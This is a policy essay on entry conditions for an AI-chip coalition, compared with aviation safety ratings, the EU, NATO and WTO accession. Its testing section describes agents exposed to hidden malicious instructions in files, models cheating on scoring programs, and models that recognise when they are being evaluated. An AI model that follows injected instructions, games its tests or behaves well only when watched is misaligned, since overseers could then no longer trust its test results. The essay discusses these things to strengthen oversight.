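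Import restrictions are the weakest part of the proposal. Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods, but even physical goods can escape the restrictions. If engineers use an uncertified model to help design a car, nothing in the finished car shows it. Certified timber also looks like any other timber, so forestry certifies every trader who handles the wood. Doing that for AI would mean tracking its use in nearly every industry. Members could block AI services that uncertified countries sell directly, and they could certainly withhold chips, which is the only sanction Belfield's chip agreement needs.

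Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review of treaties by Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that enforcement through trade or finance works better than most alternatives. That supports this kind of enforcement in general, but governments probably accept it mostly where they already agree on the aim.

### The aviation precedent

Civil aviation has used a version of this system for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards, audits national regulators and publishes the results. Individual governments impose most of the penalties. *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether a country, rather than a particular airline, can meet ICAO standards. The FAA looks at eight elements of oversight, including the country's aviation laws, how it trains technical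 staff, how it licenses and monitors airlines, and whether it resolves safety problems.

According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a single serious deficiency, such as missing laws or too few qualified staff, is enough to put a country in Category 2. Its airlines can then keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer surveillance, but cannot expand or change them. Airlines that do not already fly there cannot start. The country's airlines can still offer new services by hiring an aircraft and crew from an American airline or one from a Category 1 country.

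The FAA downgraded Mexico from Category 1 to Category 2 in May 2021. Mexican airlines could not open new routes to the United States, whatever their own safety records, and American airlines could no longer sell tickets under their own names on Mexican-operated flights. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023) reports that the agency sent teams of experts several times to help the Mexican regulator fix the problems. Mexico regained Category 1 in September 2023, after almost 28 months, according to Courthouse News. When the FAA published its ratings in April 2025, only four of more than 80 entries were in Category 2: Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a shared entry for six Eastern Caribbean states.

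An AI coalition could use a similar penalty. If a member's oversight fell short, the others could stop sending it more chips but let its companies keep using the ones they had. Those companies could still rent computing power from a properly supervised provider abroad, much as a Mexican airline could hire a supervised aircraft. Founders would be more likely to carry out this threat than a threat to cut a partner off completely. The affected companies would also have a strong reason to press their own government for better regulation.

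The analogy with aviation is limited because a country can refuse to let an aircraft land, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model across a border. Aviation regulators also had decades of accident investigations to learn from before they settled on many of their standards.

The assessor is not always reliable either. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX, but two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China and the EU grounded the model before the United States did. A coalition that relied on its leading member to assess the others would also need someone to assess that member.

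### The network of national institutes

The closest thing to a shared testing body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

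The network appears to have no published procedure for joining. Members take part through AI safety institutes or other offices with a government mandate, so an applicant would presumably need one of those and the agreement of existing members. The work is technical, and there is no public sign that members have promised one another to require testing by developers or to act on failed tests. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said in February that the US institute would use the network's discussions to advocate for American interests and high-quality measurement.

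Members have run three joint tests, mostly to improve their testing methods. The first was in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third and largest tested AI agents, models that plan and carry out tasks using tools such as email. Every member except the United States took part.

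*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise, one part of which tested two anonymous models on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Some tasks asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but involved a file containing a hidden malicious instruction. A third group left out something the agent should have asked about, such as which of two people with the same name should receive an email. The tools only simulated real actions, so a failure did no damage. Two other models judged what the agents did, and people who spoke each language then made their own assessment.

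The testers had to define safety differently for different tasks. An agent passed the fake-passport task only if it refused. However, it failed if it refused an innocent task because of a hidden instruction, since the safe response was to ignore the instruction and finish the task.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the better of the two models had a pass rate of about 57% in its best language, and the other about 35%. The AI judges disagreed with the human assessors in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. A national institute that used only AI judges to save money could therefore approve behaviour that a person would reject.

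In the other part of the exercise, British, Australian and EU testers measured two models' hacking skills under different settings to see how much the results changed. Making the output more random worsened one model's performance but hardly affected the other's. Doubling the amount of text each model could process per attempt made almost no difference. But the models ran into faults in the test software on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed.

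Software faults in a test of a dangerous ability can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and software faults affected 40% of its 60 failures. Without the faults, it might have solved as many as 64. A government that wanted its national company to pass would have little reason to look for the faults.

In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for evaluators who run existing tests and grade the answers by computer. It does not cover tests of agents, tests of safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, or how to interpret results. A coalition that wanted a common pass mark would therefore have to negotiate it almost from scratch.

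No AI coalition appears to make safety testing a condition of entry. Pax Silica's Declaration concerns supply chains, and WAICO's published aims centre on technical standards and cooperation. The EU comes closest, because its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. However, that duty falls on companies offering models in the EU, and no country joins the EU for its AI rules.

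### Why a fixed score makes a poor condition

A coalition's founders might prefer a numerical threshold to detailed institutional requirements. One possible measure is a model's time horizon, which the American research organisation METR estimates. It is the length of time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A coalition could require its members to block any model with a time horizon above 16 hours.

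In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The model would be within a 16-hour limit on the first estimate but exceed it on the other two.

A model might cheat on a test by exploiting a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Counting this as a failure makes sense if the test is meant to show whether the model can do the task. If the test is meant to show what the model can achieve by any means, cheating might count as a success, and the ability to get around controls is itself a concern. A government with a national company close to the limit could make a good case for whichever rule let the company pass.

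Chance also affects scores. The fraud and leakage tests contained roughly 160 tasks in each language. If a model passes 57% of 158 tasks, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 158) ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percentage points either way. That is too wide to say whether the model really meets a 60% minimum. The choice of judge could matter even more. If an AI judge disagreed with people on 23% of tasks and every disagreement was too lenient, the same model would score 80%.

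Some models can also tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its score is a poor guide to how it treats customers. UK AISI recommends realistic tasks and tools partly for this reason, but realistic tests are expensive, and improved models may still recognise them.

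Tests also become too easy. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls a test saturated once it no longer separates the strongest models. If an entry condition relies on a saturated test of safe behaviour, everyone passes and the condition excludes nobody. The highest pass rates in the network's earlier test of conversations were about 99%, compared with 57% for the best agent in a later test. The figures are not directly comparable because the models and topics differed, but a pass mark based only on conversations could easily have missed the problems with agents.

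With a test of dangerous abilities, every new model exceeds the limit, so members have to either block all of them or stop applying the rule. They would probably stop applying it.

Keeping the questions secret keeps a test useful for longer, because developers cannot train their models on the answers. But an applicant would then have to accept a result based on questions it had never seen, perhaps written by a rival. Close allies may tolerate this, but it would be hard to ask of a government that already suspects the coalition of protecting American companies.

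### Conditions on procedure and conditions on results

An entry condition can set the score a model must reach or stay below, or it can set out how governments and developers must test. A condition on procedure could, for instance, require them to test before release and again after major changes, to decide in advance how to score cheating, and to keep full records that another institute can check. It could also name the official who must decide what happens after a failure.

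Procedural rules should stay useful for longer than technical ones. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) recommends that certification schemes emphasise lasting governance criteria, such as ethics training for developers, and adjust technical criteria as AI changes. Procedural rules also suit states that have no frontier model to score but can run a competent institute.

One objection is that a government can follow the procedure perfectly and still allow a dangerous release, or follow it only on paper. Cihon and colleagues warn of certificates that organisations display without changing what they do, and FATF found a similar gap between countries' laws and how well those laws work. People ultimately care whether AI is safe, and a condition that covers only procedure may not ensure that.

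One answer is to test the national institute instead of the model. Existing members could plant a dangerous ability in a model, give the model to an applicant's institute without saying what the ability was, and see whether the institute found it. The Anthropic experiment suggests that this is feasible. Members could plant a different ability each year, so the exercise would stay useful longer than a fixed set of questions. However, it would measure only the institute's competence, and the applicant's government might still ignore the institute's findings.

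Test scores could trigger a review instead of serving as pass marks. If any reasonable reading of a test result exceeded an agreed threshold, the government would have to investigate before release and publish its reasons for allowing or delaying the model. With a 16-hour threshold, two of METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol would have triggered a review without anyone first having to settle the argument about cheating. A technical committee could raise or replace the threshold as models improved, without reopening the membership agreement.

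A government could review a dangerous model and still release it. The coalition would then need to let other members restrict that model in their own markets, even if those members had promised to accept the first government's test results.

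## Step-by-step candidacy in the EU and NATO

An AI coalition could present all four terms to an applicant at once and ask it to accept or refuse. The European Union instead spreads its conditions over many years and checks each batch before a candidate can move on to the next. NATO uses a looser version of this process. In both organizations, any single member can block an applicant that has done everything the others asked.

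### From application to entry

In June 1993 EU leaders agreed in Copenhagen on three tests for future members, with the formerly communist countries in mind. A candidate needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It needs a market economy that can cope with competition inside the EU. It must also be able to take on the obligations of membership, which mostly means adopting and applying all EU law. The leaders added that the EU itself had to be able to absorb new members, a condition over which candidates have little control.

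Nobody could test a country directly against criteria this broad, so the procedure breaks them into smaller pieces:

1. A state applies to the Council, where the member governments sit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives an opinion on the application.
2. The governments decide unanimously whether to make the state a candidate. This gives it no vote and no right to join.
3. They decide, again unanimously, to open negotiations, and agree on a framework for them.
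4. Commission officials compare the candidate's laws with EU law, which is called screening. The EU divides the talks into 35 chapters, such as taxation or transport, and groups 33 of them into six clusters.
5. The candidate works through the opening benchmarks for a cluster. An accession benchmark is a stated test that a candidate must pass before its application moves to the next stage. The governments then open the cluster by unanimous vote.
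6. Each chapter has closing benchmarks. Once the candidate meets them, the governments can unanimously close the chapter.
7. When every chapter is closed, the two sides finish an accession treaty. The European Parliament has to consent, and the candidate and every member state have to ratify.

In accession negotiations, a candidate can ask for more time to apply some rules and can argue about money, but it cannot bargain over most EU law. The Commission reports on each candidate every year. The EU closes each chapter provisionally and can return to it until the two sides have agreed on everything (The Brussels Times, *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed*, 2026).

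Opening six clusters and closing 33 chapters takes at least 39 unanimous decisions, on top of those about candidate status, the framework and the treaty. If each of the 39 independently had a 2% chance of being vetoed, the chance of getting through them all without a veto would be 0.98³⁹, or about 45%. When the EU opened chapters one at a time, there were 66 such decisions, and the chance would have been about 26%. The 2% is invented, and a veto usually delays a candidate instead of ending its application. Still, a government that is fairly confident about each vote has good reason to doubt that it will get through all of them without a veto.

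### What changed in 2020

In February 2020, the Commission proposed the reform that introduced clusters. *The Revised Enlargement Methodology for the Western Balkans* (Bargiacchi, 2020) discusses the reform alongside the vetoes that had stopped Albania and North Macedonia from starting talks a few months earlier. France, which had cast the most important veto, wanted a stricter procedure before any new talks began.

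The European Commission's *Enhancing the accession process* (2020) puts courts, fundamental rights, public administration and a few related subjects into a "fundamentals" cluster that opens first and closes last. A candidate cannot close any other chapter until it has met interim benchmarks on the rule of law. This stops governments from rushing through the easy chapters and leaving the courts and corruption until the end, when the EU has already invested too much to refuse them membership.

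The reform also made it easier to reverse a candidate's progress. Member governments can pause talks in one area, suspend them altogether or reopen closed chapters. They can also withdraw early benefits and reduce funding, except support for civil society. For serious cases the Commission suggested "reverse qualified majority voting", under which its proposal to penalise a candidate takes effect unless a large majority of governments votes it down.

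The Commission wanted penalties that no single government could block, while every reward still needed all the governments to agree. Its paper says that members "shall agree to move forward" when a candidate meets the conditions, and that nobody should misuse unresolved disputes, but a Commission paper cannot remove a government's veto.

In practice, the EU often lets an unwilling candidate's accession stall. The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* reports that Turkey's talks have been at a standstill since 2018 and that the Commission calls Georgia "a candidate country in name only".

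Candidates that make reforms can get some benefits before they join, including more money, access to parts of the EU market and programmes, and observer seats at some meetings. In November 2026 the Commission presented a common framework for this early integration in energy, transport, digital policy and defence, according to Calea Europeană's *Extinderea UE* (2026).

Early benefits help because governments discount rewards that their successors will collect, but they can also weaken the incentive to finish. Suppose a candidate values membership at 10 and puts the burden of the last reforms at 3. If it already has 6 of the 10 and keeps it whatever it does, finishing brings only 4 more. With a 70% chance of delivery, those 4 are worth 2.8, which is less than the burden of the reforms, so the candidate does better to stop. If the members can take the 6 away from a candidate that stops, it does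 better to continue. It therefore made sense to introduce early benefits and reversal in the same reform.

The Brussels think tank CEPS (2020) complained that the Commission had largely ignored civil society and independent media. The complaint matters for enforcement as well as democracy, because local journalists are often the ones who find out whether a government applies the new anti-corruption law it shows visiting officials.

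### Four candidates in late 2026

Four countries were moving quickly toward EU membership by the standards of the past 15 years. The table draws mainly on Babel's *The European Commission published a report on EU enlargement* (2026), with later updates.

| Candidate | Talks began | Position in early December 2026 | Target for finishing talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montenegro | 2012 | 25 of 33 chapters provisionally closed | End of 2026 |
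| Albania | 2022 | All six clusters open, four chapters provisionally closed | End of 2027 |
| Moldova | 2024 | Four of six clusters open | Early 2028 |
| Ukraine | 2024 | Four of six clusters open | End of 2028 |

Montenegro closed 13 chapters in 2026, which the enlargement commissioner called the third-best year any candidate has had. It hopes to sign its accession treaty in June 2027 and join the EU in 2028. ABC Color's *Montenegro concluye negociaciones de fiscalidad y política regional* (2026) reports that, according to Montenegro's European affairs minister, the Commission considers the closing criteria met.

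Croatia is nevertheless delaying Montenegro's entry talks. DTT-NET's *Croatia warns Montenegro with blocking third negotiating chapter in EU entry talks* (2026) reports that the Croatian government blocked the chapters on foreign policy and transport because of a border dispute at the Prevlaka peninsula. It also reports that on 2 December the government hinted at blocking a third chapter, on the judiciary and fundamental rights, over property that Croatian families lost in the 1990s.

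Montenegro's president likened this to blackmail. He pointed out that Croatia had joined while its own border dispute with Slovenia was unsettled, and offered to go to an international court or arbitration, according to Infostart's *Egy határvita boríthatja Montenegró uniós álmát* (2026). Croatia's prime minister refused arbitration because of his country's experience with Slovenia. In Koha Jonë's *Kroacia kushtëzon anëtarësimin e Malit të Zi në BE*, he also rejects the comparison with the Slovenian dispute, saying that Montenegro belonged to the Yugoslavia that attacked Croatia. He adds that he would treat any challenge to the land border as a territorial claim.

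Croatia has a reasonable motive for raising these issues now, because it will have much less leverage once Montenegro is a member with its own veto. But every neighbour of every candidate can reason the same way, and a demand carries the most weight in the last weeks of the talks.

Hungary blocked Ukraine's talks for 17 months and lifted its veto in June 2026 after a change of government. Within weeks the new government threatened to block Ukraine again over the rights of the Hungarian minority. On 12 October Ukraine's parliament passed a law on education in minority languages, and the next day the EU opened two more clusters. Hungary's demand was at least close to the Copenhagen test on minorities, whereas the Prevlaka border is unrelated to Montenegro's transport law.

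Hungary's veto against Ukraine also delayed Moldova, which had no dispute with Hungary, because the EU has moved the two applicants forward together, as Digi24's *Pas important pentru parcursul european al Republicii Moldova și Ucrainei* (2026) notes. If an AI coalition admits applicants in groups, a veto against one could likewise delay the others.

On 20 November EU ambassadors approved the screening results for the last two clusters for Ukraine and Moldova. According to UA.News' *Hungary has lifted its veto on moving forward with negotiations* (2026), both candidates still had to present negotiating positions, and all member governments had to agree on a common position, before a conference could open the clusters, possibly on 15 December. Closing chapters will be harder. The Kyiv Independent's *Hungary lifts block on further progress for Ukraine, Moldova EU membership bids* reports that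 Moldova has essentially met its interim rule-of-law benchmarks, while Ukraine still has work to do before it can close any chapter.

### Whether the prospect of membership changed anyone

*EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighbourhood* (Schimmelfennig and Scholtz, 2008) is a quantitative study of 36 countries from 1988 to 2004. It related changes in democracy to what the EU was offering at the time, while allowing for economic development and contact with democratic neighbours. Membership offers had a strong effect across different versions of the analysis, but offers of partnership or cooperation without membership had no reliable effect. The second result matters more for an AI coalition, because its rewards look much more like partnership.

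The EU's influence is hard to measure because countries that would reform anyway also apply. If the five keenest reformers out of ten countries apply, they will reform more than the other five even if the EU has no influence. Following the same countries over time helps to show whether they improved after the offer, but the EU may have made offers to countries it could already see improving. Plümper, Schneider and Troeger, in *The Politics of EU Eastern Enlargement* (2006), therefore modelled a country's decision to apply separately from the EU's decision to accept it, since looking only at accepted applicants would mix the two.

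Another way to address the problem is to look at governments that did not want to reform. Vachudova did this in *Europe Undivided* (2005), which compares six countries. In Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, reformers took power soon after communism fell and would probably have done much of what the EU wanted anyway. In Romania, Bulgaria and Slovakia, the first governments had more to gain from slow reform. Vachudova found that the attraction of the EU had little effect on those three in the early 1990s. The EU's influence grew from about 1995, when it began to set out conditions and judge candidates against them.

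Slovakia is the clearest case. In 1997 the EU excluded it on political grounds from the first group of countries invited to negotiate. Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar did not change how he governed, but the exclusion gave his opponents an argument that voters could understand. After the 1998 election, his opponents had enough seats to form a government. Slovakia started talks in 2000 and joined in 2004 with the countries that had started before it.

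Six countries are a small sample, and elections have many causes. Mečiar's party still won slightly more votes than any other in 1998. Even so, the Slovak government was not already willing to reform, so the case supports a real effect of conditions. The EU did not persuade that government, and its conditions seem to have mattered because they helped the government's domestic rivals.

Kelley's *Ethnic Politics in Europe* (2004) compared policy decisions about ethnic minorities within each of four countries (Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania), which removes some of the differences between keen and reluctant applicants. When domestic opposition was strong, persuasion by international bodies rarely worked, but tying the same request to membership usually did.

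Together, these studies make it unlikely that the EU merely admitted countries that would have reformed anyway. They don't allow a precise estimate of how much of the reform the EU caused, and they mostly cover years in which candidates had good reason to expect admission.

### North Macedonia and the price of a broken promise

That belief faded in North Macedonia, which applied to join the EU in 2004, as the Republic of Macedonia, and became a candidate in 2005. The Commission recommended opening talks in 2009, but Greece objected to the country's name, which it took to imply a claim on the Greek region of Macedonia. Greece had already blocked an invitation to NATO in 2008. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that this broke an agreement between the two countries, but the ruling did not get Macedonia into NATO.

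In 2018 the two governments agreed that Macedonia would become North Macedonia and Greece would stop blocking its accession. The name change was unpopular, and turnout in the referendum was only about 37%, but the government won the two-thirds majority it needed in parliament. Greece kept its word, and North Macedonia joined NATO in March 2020.

North Macedonia did not get the same result from the EU. France vetoed the opening of membership talks in October 2019, and Prime Minister Zoran Zaev, who had staked his career on the deal, called an early election within days. France dropped its veto the following spring, but Bulgaria blocked the talks in November 2020 over history and language. Under a compromise that France brokered in 2022, North Macedonia agreed to amend its constitution to include Bulgarians among the peoples it names. The amendment needs another two-thirds majority, which the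 present government has failed to find, according to Tv Klan's *Dy dekada pritje për BE-në, një tjetër pengesë nga Bullgaria* (2026). The country's president says about 80% of citizens oppose the amendment.

Prime Minister Hristijan Mickoski explained the reluctance in November 2026, in Fakti.bg's *Mickoski*: "No one can promise that these will be the last amendments." He has an obvious political interest in saying so, but he is right that no single member can promise it, since the other 26 would each have to make and keep the same promise.

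The earlier inequality, with rivals left out, shows the damage. Assuming membership is worth 10 and each constitutional change has a value of −3, a government that put the chance of delivery at 80% in 2018 would have expected to gain 8 − 3 = 5 by agreeing. If it puts the chance at 25% after two more vetoes, agreeing to an equally hard demand has an expected value of 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so it refuses. The reward and the difficulty of the demand are the same as before, but q is lower. Bulgaria now faces a refusal because of a loss of trust that France helped to cause.

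In September, Mickoski proposed a change in timing. DTT-NET's *North Macedonia’s PM ready to change Constitution imposed by Bulgaria* (2026) reports that parliament would pass the amendment now, but it would take effect only after every member state had ratified the accession treaty. In the example, North Macedonia would lose the 3 only if it gained the 10, so the offer would be worth 0.25 × (10 − 3) = 1.75, and accepting it would be worthwhile at any chance above zero.

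The arithmetic makes the offer look somewhat better than it is, because politicians who vote for an unpopular amendment lose votes at the next election whenever it takes effect. Bulgaria would also have to trust that no later parliament would repeal the amendment before it took effect. Bulgaria can fairly point out that North Macedonia's previous government accepted this condition in 2022, so it is North Macedonia that has yet to keep its promise. By November the amendment had still not passed.

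An AI coalition could use laws with a delayed start more easily than the EU can. An applicant could pass a strict re-export law that takes effect on the day the first licensed chips arrive. The coalition's founder would see the law before shipping any chips, and the applicant would not be bound by it unless the chips arrived.

### NATO's Membership Action Plan

NATO admits a European state only if all its members agree to invite it and then ratify its accession. It admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in March 1999, and the following month it set up a programme for the countries still waiting to join. NATO's *Membership Action Plan (MAP)* (1999) offers these countries a list of activities to help them prepare and leaves decisions about reform to their governments.

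Each country writes an annual national programme covering five areas: politics and the economy, defence, resources, the security of classified information, and law. A country might plan to strengthen civilian control of the army in one year and set up a vetting system for officials in the next. USINFO's *NATO In The 21st Century* explains that the countries choose their own objectives, targets and timetables. NATO gives them feedback and advice on the results.

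Meeting these targets does not move a country to the next stage, as meeting EU benchmarks does. The plan expressly contains no list of membership criteria, no timetable for a decision and no guarantee of entry. However, NATO's leaders agreed to review enlargement again no later than 2002, according to the White House's *NATO Summit* (1999). They did, and seven of the nine original participants joined in 2004. North Macedonia, another of the nine, spent almost 21 years in the plan.

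The vagueness suited members that wanted to keep their options open, but it also let the plan's role change. By 2008 governments on all sides treated admission to the plan as the last step before an invitation, although its text does not describe it that way. At the Bucharest summit that April, the United States wanted to offer the plan to Ukraine and Georgia, but Germany and France refused. The compromise declared that the two countries "will become members of NATO" but did not admit them to the plan or set a date for membership.

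So Ukraine and Georgia had a promise of membership without a programme for reaching it, which was probably worse than having both or neither. Russia could treat them as future members of a hostile alliance, the danger Kydd described for states left outside, while NATO had no duty to defend them. Russia invaded Georgia four months after the summit. People still argue about how much the summit contributed, since Russia had other reasons and had been pressuring Georgia for years.

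At the Vilnius summit in July 2023, NATO dropped the requirement that Ukraine go through the Membership Action Plan. NATO would still invite Ukraine only "when Allies agree and conditions are met", and it did not publish a list of the conditions. The waiver removed one stage at which a member could object, but members could still object at the final stage.

### Finland and Sweden

Finland and Sweden never took part in the plan. They applied together on 18 May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and NATO invited them to join six weeks later. Finland became a member on 4 April 2023, less than eleven months after applying. Both countries were long-standing democracies with capable armed forces that had trained with NATO's for decades, so they would have gained little from a preparation programme.

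Sweden's entry took more than twice as long, and it joined on 7 March 2024. Turkey accused it of sheltering Kurdish militants, and demanded tougher action against them and an end to restrictions on arms exports to Turkey. Sweden amended its constitution, passed a new anti-terrorism law and allowed the exports again. Turkey also wanted F-16 fighter jets from the United States, which approved the sale within days of Turkey's ratification. Hungary was the last member to ratify.

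None of these demands concerned Sweden's fitness for membership, and Sweden could hardly have met them in advance because it did not know what they would be. Skipping a formal candidacy spared Sweden years of paperwork but did not protect it from the kind of veto that North Macedonia and Montenegro met in the EU. An applicant that the other members badly want can be even more exposed, because a reluctant member can demand concessions from all of them in return for approving the applicant's entry.

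### Whether NATO's offer spread democracy

In *Why NATO Enlargement Does Not Spread Democracy* (2001), Reiter argued that the prospect of joining had done little for democracy in the three countries that entered in 1999, because they were already committed to it and EU membership was a stronger incentive. He added that NATO had tolerated coups and authoritarian rule in member states during the Cold War, as in Greece, Turkey and Portugal, so candidates had little reason to think democracy was essential for membership.

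Later work found effects in areas Reiter had not focused on. Epstein's *NATO Enlargement and the Spread of Democracy* (2005) looked at how countries controlled their armed forces. It found that NATO helped bring a fairly independent military under civilian authority in Poland, Reiter's best example of a country that needed no encouragement. Gibler and Sewell's *External Threat and Democracy* (2006) argued that NATO mattered mainly by making its neighbourhood safer, because governments under less threat from abroad have less need and less excuse to concentrate power. The paper found support for this in the record of the former Soviet states.

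These findings are compatible with Reiter's if NATO changed some institutions without determining whether countries became democracies. NATO's separate contribution is probably impossible to measure because all seven countries that joined it in 2004 were also applying to the EU, and all seven had joined the EU by 2007. The EU offered more and checked candidates more closely, so it probably deserves most of the credit. Finland and Sweden don't help answer the question because they were stable democracies long before they applied.

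### What an AI coalition could copy

AI coalitions could easily adopt dated steps. The Commission's 2026 package includes one-year roadmaps for the four leading candidates, so each government knows what it is supposed to do by the end of 2027. Malaysia and Singapore, which have no stated route off the American chip list, would benefit from similar roadmaps. A founder could also commit to a date for its decision, as NATO did in 1999, even if it could not promise the outcome.

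Chips are particularly well suited to early benefits because a founder can ship them in batches. A state due to receive access to 40,000 chips might get 5,000 after passing a re-export law, another 10,000 after sharing customs records and admitting inspectors, and the last 25,000 after a year without unexplained losses. If the state turned out to be reselling chips at the first stage, it could divert at most 5,000. The founder could not recover those, but the state would know that the founder still held the other 35,000.

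A coalition should be more careful about copying the EU and NATO voting rules. It could require unanimity for the framework and for final admission, and let an independent secretariat or a majority of members decide whether an applicant has passed each step in between. Members with a bilateral complaint would then have to raise it at the start, when the applicant could still decide that joining would demand too much. They would lose some leverage, and some might refuse to join on those terms. Pax Silica has a different problem. Because the United States issues both the invitations and the chip licences, it can grant benefits quickly, but a later US government can reverse those decisions.

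None of these coalitions can offer a reward as large as EU membership. *Institutional Integration and Economic Growth in Europe* (Campos, Coricelli and Moretti, 2019) compares countries that joined with weighted combinations of similar countries that did not. It estimates that without membership, incomes per person would on average have been around 10% lower ten years after entry. For a country with a national income of $20 billion, a gain of that size is roughly $2 billion a year. At the earlier price of about $31,000 each, that would buy some 65,000 H100s a year, whereas a coalition only offers permission to buy chips. EU members also get a vote on the bloc's laws, and their citizens can live and work across the EU.

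An AI coalition can ask less of applicants than the EU or NATO can, because it offers a smaller reward. Few governments would change their constitutions for a chip licence, though many might change a customs law. The coalition would also need to get a willing applicant through its steps in a year or two, while the chips it was offering were still worth having. Montenegro has been negotiating with the EU for 14 years, and in that time a benchmark that named a particular chip or model would have gone out of date many times.

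## Negotiated entry to the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members, which trade under common rules. Under Article XII of its founding agreement, a state joins "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO". The article puts no limit on those terms, so existing members can ask for whatever they think they can get. An applicant therefore knows much less at the start about what joining will involve than an applicant to the EU, which knows it will have to adopt nearly all EU law.

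### How a country negotiates its way in

The Indian Express' *How countries join the WTO* and Brotto, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *Committing to Grow*, describe a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. The applicant sends a request, and the WTO's General Council sets up a working party. Any member can join it. Past working parties have had between 17 and 62 members, and the United States, the EU, Japan, Canada and Australia have joined every one.
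2. The applicant writes a long description of its trade laws and policies, which takes about two years on average.
3. Working party members send written questions about those laws, and the applicant answers them. The two sides then meet, and more questions follow. Where a law conflicts with WTO rules, the applicant has to change it.
4. Meanwhile, individual members bargain with the applicant over its tariffs and over access for their service companies.
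5. Officials combine these bargains into one schedule for goods and another for services. The working party's report records the applicant's other promises, and a protocol of accession makes them binding.
6. The members approve the whole package by consensus, so any one of them can block it. The applicant joins 30 days after it notifies the WTO that it has ratified.

Concessions that an applicant makes to one member apply to all members. If Australia persuades an applicant to cut its tariff on wine from 40% to 15%, French and Chilean winemakers pay 15% too. This prevents private deals but lets some members leave the hard bargaining to others.

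Questions from working party members can change a country's policy well before it joins. Comoros had a state monopoly on rice imports, and members kept asking about it. The government resisted at first, then ended the monopoly by decree in June 2023. Comoros and Timor-Leste joined in 2024, and no new members have joined since.

Brotto and colleagues put the average time from application to membership at 9.3 years. The Kyrgyz Republic was the fastest, at 2.8 years, and Seychelles the slowest, at 19.9. On average, the 36 economies that joined under Article XII between 1995 and 2023 answered 1,019 questions, passed 136 laws and made 40 specific commitments, but these numbers varied greatly from one economy to another.

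| Member | Joined | Years taken | Questions answered | Laws passed | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 1996 | 3 | 111 | 69 | 21 |
| Kyrgyz Republic | 1998 | 3 | 952 | 155 | 29 |
| China | 2001 | 15 | 3,029 | 441 | 82 |
| Ukraine | 2008 | 14 | 3,810 | 385 | 64 |
| Russia | 2012 | 19 | 2,566 | 529 | 163 |
| Seychelles | 2015 | 20 | 1,043 | 287 | 40 |

Uzbekistan will take longer to join than any of them. It applied in December 1994, and its talks stopped for 15 years before resuming in 2020. *Uzbekistan advances global trade ties with successful WTO talks* (Ismailov, 2026) reports that the country had concluded 33 bilateral agreements by May 2026. The WTO (2026) reported in November that some bilateral deals, several laws and farm support were still outstanding.

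A successful applicant may not get everything it negotiated for, because an existing member can refuse to apply WTO rules to a newcomer. The United States at first did this to the Kyrgyz Republic, Mongolia and Georgia.

### What China agreed to in 2001

China asked in 1986 to rejoin the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that preceded the WTO, and finally became a WTO member in December 2001. Qin (2003), in *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the WTO Legal System*, points out that the main text of every other protocol up to then was about two pages of standard wording. China's ran to eleven pages, and it made another 143 paragraphs of the working party's report binding. (Counts of China's commitments differ, and the 82 in the table is among the lowest.)

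Many of these commitments were "WTO-plus", meaning they went beyond what the WTO agreements required of existing members. The protocol, *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (WTO, 2001), allowed China to enforce only the trade laws it had published and required it to set up independent tribunals to review officials' decisions. China could not make foreign companies hand over technology in return for permission to invest, and it gave up taxes on exports except for listed products. WTO bodies would review its progress every year for eight years, with a final review by the tenth year.

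Tailored terms can hold one member to stricter rules than others. WTO rules generally allow export taxes, but China promised in its accession protocol to limit its own. In 2014 WTO judges found that China's taxes on exports of rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum broke that promise, and that it could not justify them under the WTO's general exceptions, such as the one for protecting health. A mineral exporter that had not made this promise could have charged the same taxes lawfully.

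China also accepted weaker protection for its exports. For 12 years, other members could restrict a Chinese product if rapidly rising imports were a significant cause of "material injury" to their producers. The ordinary WTO safeguard requires serious injury, which is harder to prove, and normally applies to imports from every country. The United States used the China-specific safeguard in 2009 to put a 35% tariff on Chinese tyres, and China lost its challenge at the WTO.

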